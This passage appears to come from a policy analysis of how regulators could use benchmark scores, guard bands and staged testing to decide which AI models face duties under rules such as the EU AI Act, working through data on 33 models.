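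The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which the authority acts. In one of the guide's examples, the police use a radar with a standard error of 2 per cent where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, they issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more, so the margin favours the driver. An international standard for manufactured parts sets the margin against the manufacturer. A part passes only if its measurement is inside the permitted range by at least two standard errors, which keeps the chance of passing a bad part to 2.3 per cent or less.

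A rule for AI models can use both margins. Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit is GPT-4o's composite score of 0.993, and the standard error is about 0.13 for models near it. On a bell curve, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.64 standard errors above the average and another 5 per cent lie more than 1.64 below it. The band is therefore

0.993 ± 1.64 × 0.13 = 0.78 to 1.20

Seven of the 33 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash up to o3-mini, score above the band. Four score inside it (Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o), and the other 22, from Nova Pro down, score below it. A regulator could cover the seven models above the band, exempt the 22 below it and treat the four inside it as undecided.

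A more precise test would narrow the band, but not by much. If GPQA-diamond were expanded to 1,000 questions, the band would run from 0.86 to 1.12, which would settle the status of GPT-4o mini but leave the other three undecided.

People also adjust to a guard band once they know about it. Drivers who have learned that tickets start at 107 km/h can drive at 106, and developers could aim just below whatever score triggers consequences. More models would then score close to that threshold, where mistakes are most common.

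### Errors outside the band

DeepSeek-R1 is among the 22 models below the band only because it repeatedly reached its output limit before answering. Its score is 28 standard errors below the threshold. A band wide enough to include it would include 31 of the 33 models.

OIML assumes that whoever uses a guard band has already corrected the known systematic errors. In its drug-testing example, a laboratory first adds a known amount of the steroid nandrolone to ten clean samples and checks that its method measures them correctly. A regulator could similarly run models with known scores through each developer's test set-up. At least one of these models would have to reason at length, because GPT-4o answers briefly and the output limit didn't affect it.

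A rule could also reject any score below the guessing rate, which would flag five of the 22 models, including DeepSeek-R1. The regulator should treat a flagged score as missing and order a new run, since a broken test can't show whether the model is weak.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The 5 per cent risk behind the band is a common convention, but a regulator can derive a better figure from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model's true level is at or above the limit, and suppose for now that every such model is dangerous. Missing a dangerous model costs M, and testing a harmless one costs T. Exempting the model has an expected cost of p × M, while testing it has an expected waste of (1 − p) × T. Testing is the better choice when

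p > T / (M + T)

Suppose a needless test costs €1 million and a missed model causes €19 million of harm on average. The regulator should then test any model whose probability p of needing a test is above 5 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, p is about 6.7 per cent, so exempting it would cost €1.27 million on average and testing it €0.93 million. For Nova Pro, p is about 2.5 per cent, so exempting it would cost €0.48 million and testing it €0.97 million. The regulator should therefore test GPT-4o mini and exempt Nova Pro, which puts the line at 0.78, the lower edge of the band.

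The upper edge has a similar justification. If imposing the full duties on a harmless model wastes 19 times as much as testing a model that needs them, the regulator should skip the test only when p is above 95 per cent, which means a score above 1.20.

The table shows where to set the lower line for other costs. Its last two columns use the earlier bell-curve estimate instead of assuming that every model above the limit is dangerous. In that estimate, a tenth of models are dangerous and the average only partly predicts which ones.

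| Cost of a missed model, in needless tests | Test if the probability exceeds | Line, allowing for chance error only | Models tested, of 33 | Share to test if the average has a correlation of 0.86 with danger | Share to test if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.99 | 9 | 7% | 2% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.83 | 10 | 23% | 33% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.78 | 11 | 30% | 52% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.69 | 12 | 46% | 83% |

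If chance error were the only source of uncertainty, even a ratio of 99 to 1 would add just three models to the nine already covered. Uncertainty about whether the average predicts danger matters far more. With a correlation of 0.6 and the same ratio, the regulator should test 83 per cent of all models. The average is then hardly worth using as a screen, and it would probably be better to give every model a quick test for the specific danger.

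Nobody knows how much harm missing a dangerous model would cause, so the formula can't produce an objective line. But using it requires a regulator to state its assumptions. A regulator that sets the line at exactly 0.99 treats a missed dangerous model as no worse than an unnecessary test, which few people would defend.

### Testing in stages

With the illustrative cut-offs in the three-step procedure that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, the 33 models would fare as follows.

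| Step | Requirement | Models tested | Models remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 65% on MMLU-Pro | 33 | 14 |
| 2 | At least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | Composite of at least 0.99 after the remaining tests | 11 | 9 |

The steps end with the same nine models that full testing would cover, but take 72 test runs instead of 132. The saving would be more valuable in the full proposal, where the last step includes the expensive agent tests. In the table, failing either test in step 2 exempts a model. The proposal's wording could also mean that a model must fail both, which would leave 13 models after that step, so a law would have to specify which rule applies.

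Each step can only remove models, so the chance of missing a dangerous one grows with every step. A model with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of four independent cut-offs would pass all four only 81 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o, the reference model, took both tests in step 2 again with new questions, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of falling below 40 on GPQA-diamond and a 3 per cent chance of falling below 45 on MATH. It would fail at least one of them about one time in six. A guard band around the final score would not prevent this, because a model removed in step 2 never receives a final score.

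A rule can allow for measurement error by setting a margin below each cut-off. Cut-offs of 35.7 on GPQA-diamond and 44.4 on MATH would reduce GPT-4o's risk of falling short by chance to 1 per cent on each test. Only one more model, Llama 3.1 405B, would reach step 3 with these cut-offs.

The first cut-off needs a margin for a different reason. GPT-4o mini falls inside the guard band, but step 1 excludes it because it scores 63.2 on MMLU-Pro. That score is more than four standard errors below the cut-off, so chance doesn't explain it. The model is weaker on that test than on the others, where it beats GPT-4o in science and mathematics. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would keep it in, but would require running step 2 on four more models.

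Testing in stages can also hide a faulty run. DeepSeek-R1 would have failed step 1 and never taken GPQA-diamond, the test that revealed the fault. A regulator that tests in stages should spend some of the money it saves on giving the full set of tests to a few models that failed step 1.

### Below on every test, or below on average

A rule can exempt any model whose average is below the reference model's, or it can exempt only models that score lower on every test, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Of the 33 models in the data, 24 have a lower average than GPT-4o, but only 17 score lower on all four tests.

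Some of the seven models in between lose the exemption because of very small differences in score. Claude 3 Opus answered one more GPQA-diamond question correctly than GPT-4o did, and Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.1 points higher in mathematics. With a margin of 1.64 standard errors of the difference on each test, 21 models would qualify. The other three are Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2 7B, whose mathematics score is implausible. Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini are also inside the guard band, so with sensible margins the two approaches largely agree about which models need a closer look.

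The remaining choice is whether the margin favours the developer or further testing. The European Code of Practice favours the developer by disregarding a negligible excess over the reference model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, favours testing. It tells a company to set its cut-offs conservatively below the best scores of early 2024, and reaching any one of them leads to fuller testing. Special training on chemical or biological data also leads to fuller testing, whatever the model's scores, which covers the specialised models that an average is most likely to miss.

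### What legal effect a score should have

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the law uses it. Under automatic status, all the duties apply once a model reaches the threshold, and its developer cannot contest this. This works for revenue, which auditors can verify, but it works badly for a benchmark average because the outcome is close to random for models near the threshold.

A rebuttable presumption also imposes the duties, but lets the developer show that they should not apply. The AI Act uses this form for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must supply the evidence, which should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission accepts the argument only if the evidence is "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Before rejecting the argument, the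 Commission must show the provider a draft decision and give it access to the file. The provider must comply with the duties in the meantime. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the classification depends on the model's capabilities.

Meta might have made such an argument for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was 3.8 times the threshold. The model's composite is 3.6 standard errors below GPT-4o's, a gap too large for chance to explain, so Meta would have had a serious case if the Commission had accepted GPT-4o as the standard. The scores of Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large are too close to GPT-4o's to show a manifest difference. The word "manifestly" therefore works much like a guard band of unspecified width.

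A duty to notify is less demanding for the developer. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training starts. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. A similar notice for benchmarks could give each score, its standard error and the test settings. A mistaken notification wastes little more than paperwork, so the threshold for notifying can be low.

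The last form is a duty to test further, which best suits models whose status is undecided because it produces more evidence. More questions of the same kind would eventually settle some cases. Qwen2.5-72B would need about three and a half times as many questions to be above the limit with 95 per cent confidence, assuming its score stayed the same. Mistral Large would need about 17 times as many to be clearly below it. For a model that close to the limit, the regulator would learn more by testing for the danger itself.

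A rule based on the 33-model data could therefore combine three of these forms, leaving out automatic status. Developers would have to notify the authority of any model that scores 0.78 or more. Models scoring from 0.78 to 1.20 would undergo further tests, and those above 1.20 would be presumed subject to the duties.

A weakness would remain because only developers can rebut a presumption, and they will contest only scores that are too high. The authority itself would have to look for scores that are too low. If it fully retested five of the 22 exempt models, chosen at random, it would have a 23 per cent chance of including DeepSeek-R1, so it should also retest models with warning signs, such as an unusual number of missing answers.

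### Bright lines and judgement

A guard band replaces one sharp line with two, so similar scores can still lead to different treatment. GPT-4o mini, at 0.798, would face further tests, while a model at 0.77 would not. The band is still an improvement because much less depends on each line. With a single line at 0.99, a tiny difference in score decides whether a developer has all of the duties or none. Under a guard band, crossing the lower line leads only to a test, and crossing the upper line leads to a presumption that the developer can challenge.

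A sharp threshold has advantages. A developer can tell whether the rule applies to it without a lawyer, the authority can apply the rule cheaply, and two models with the same score get the same treatment whoever made them. These advantages are greater when the penalties are high. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company facing a fine of that size can reasonably expect to know in advance whether the rule covers it.

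But sharp thresholds go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the AI Act's compute threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from two months earlier prioritized reviewing that threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

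Officials who use their judgement can catch errors that a formula misses. An official who looked at DeepSeek-R1's answers would have seen within minutes that the model was running out of space. However, judgement is slow, two officials may disagree about similar models, and companies with large legal teams will argue their cases better. An authority under pressure from industry may also find reasons to clear models that it should examine.

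A sharp line is easiest to justify for decisions that are frequent and easy to correct, such as who must notify the authority or take another test. Judgement is worth its drawbacks when a decision is rare and expensive, such as whether a developer must delay a release. When the authority uses judgement, it should publish its reasons, as far as security allows, so that the next developer with a similar model can predict the result.
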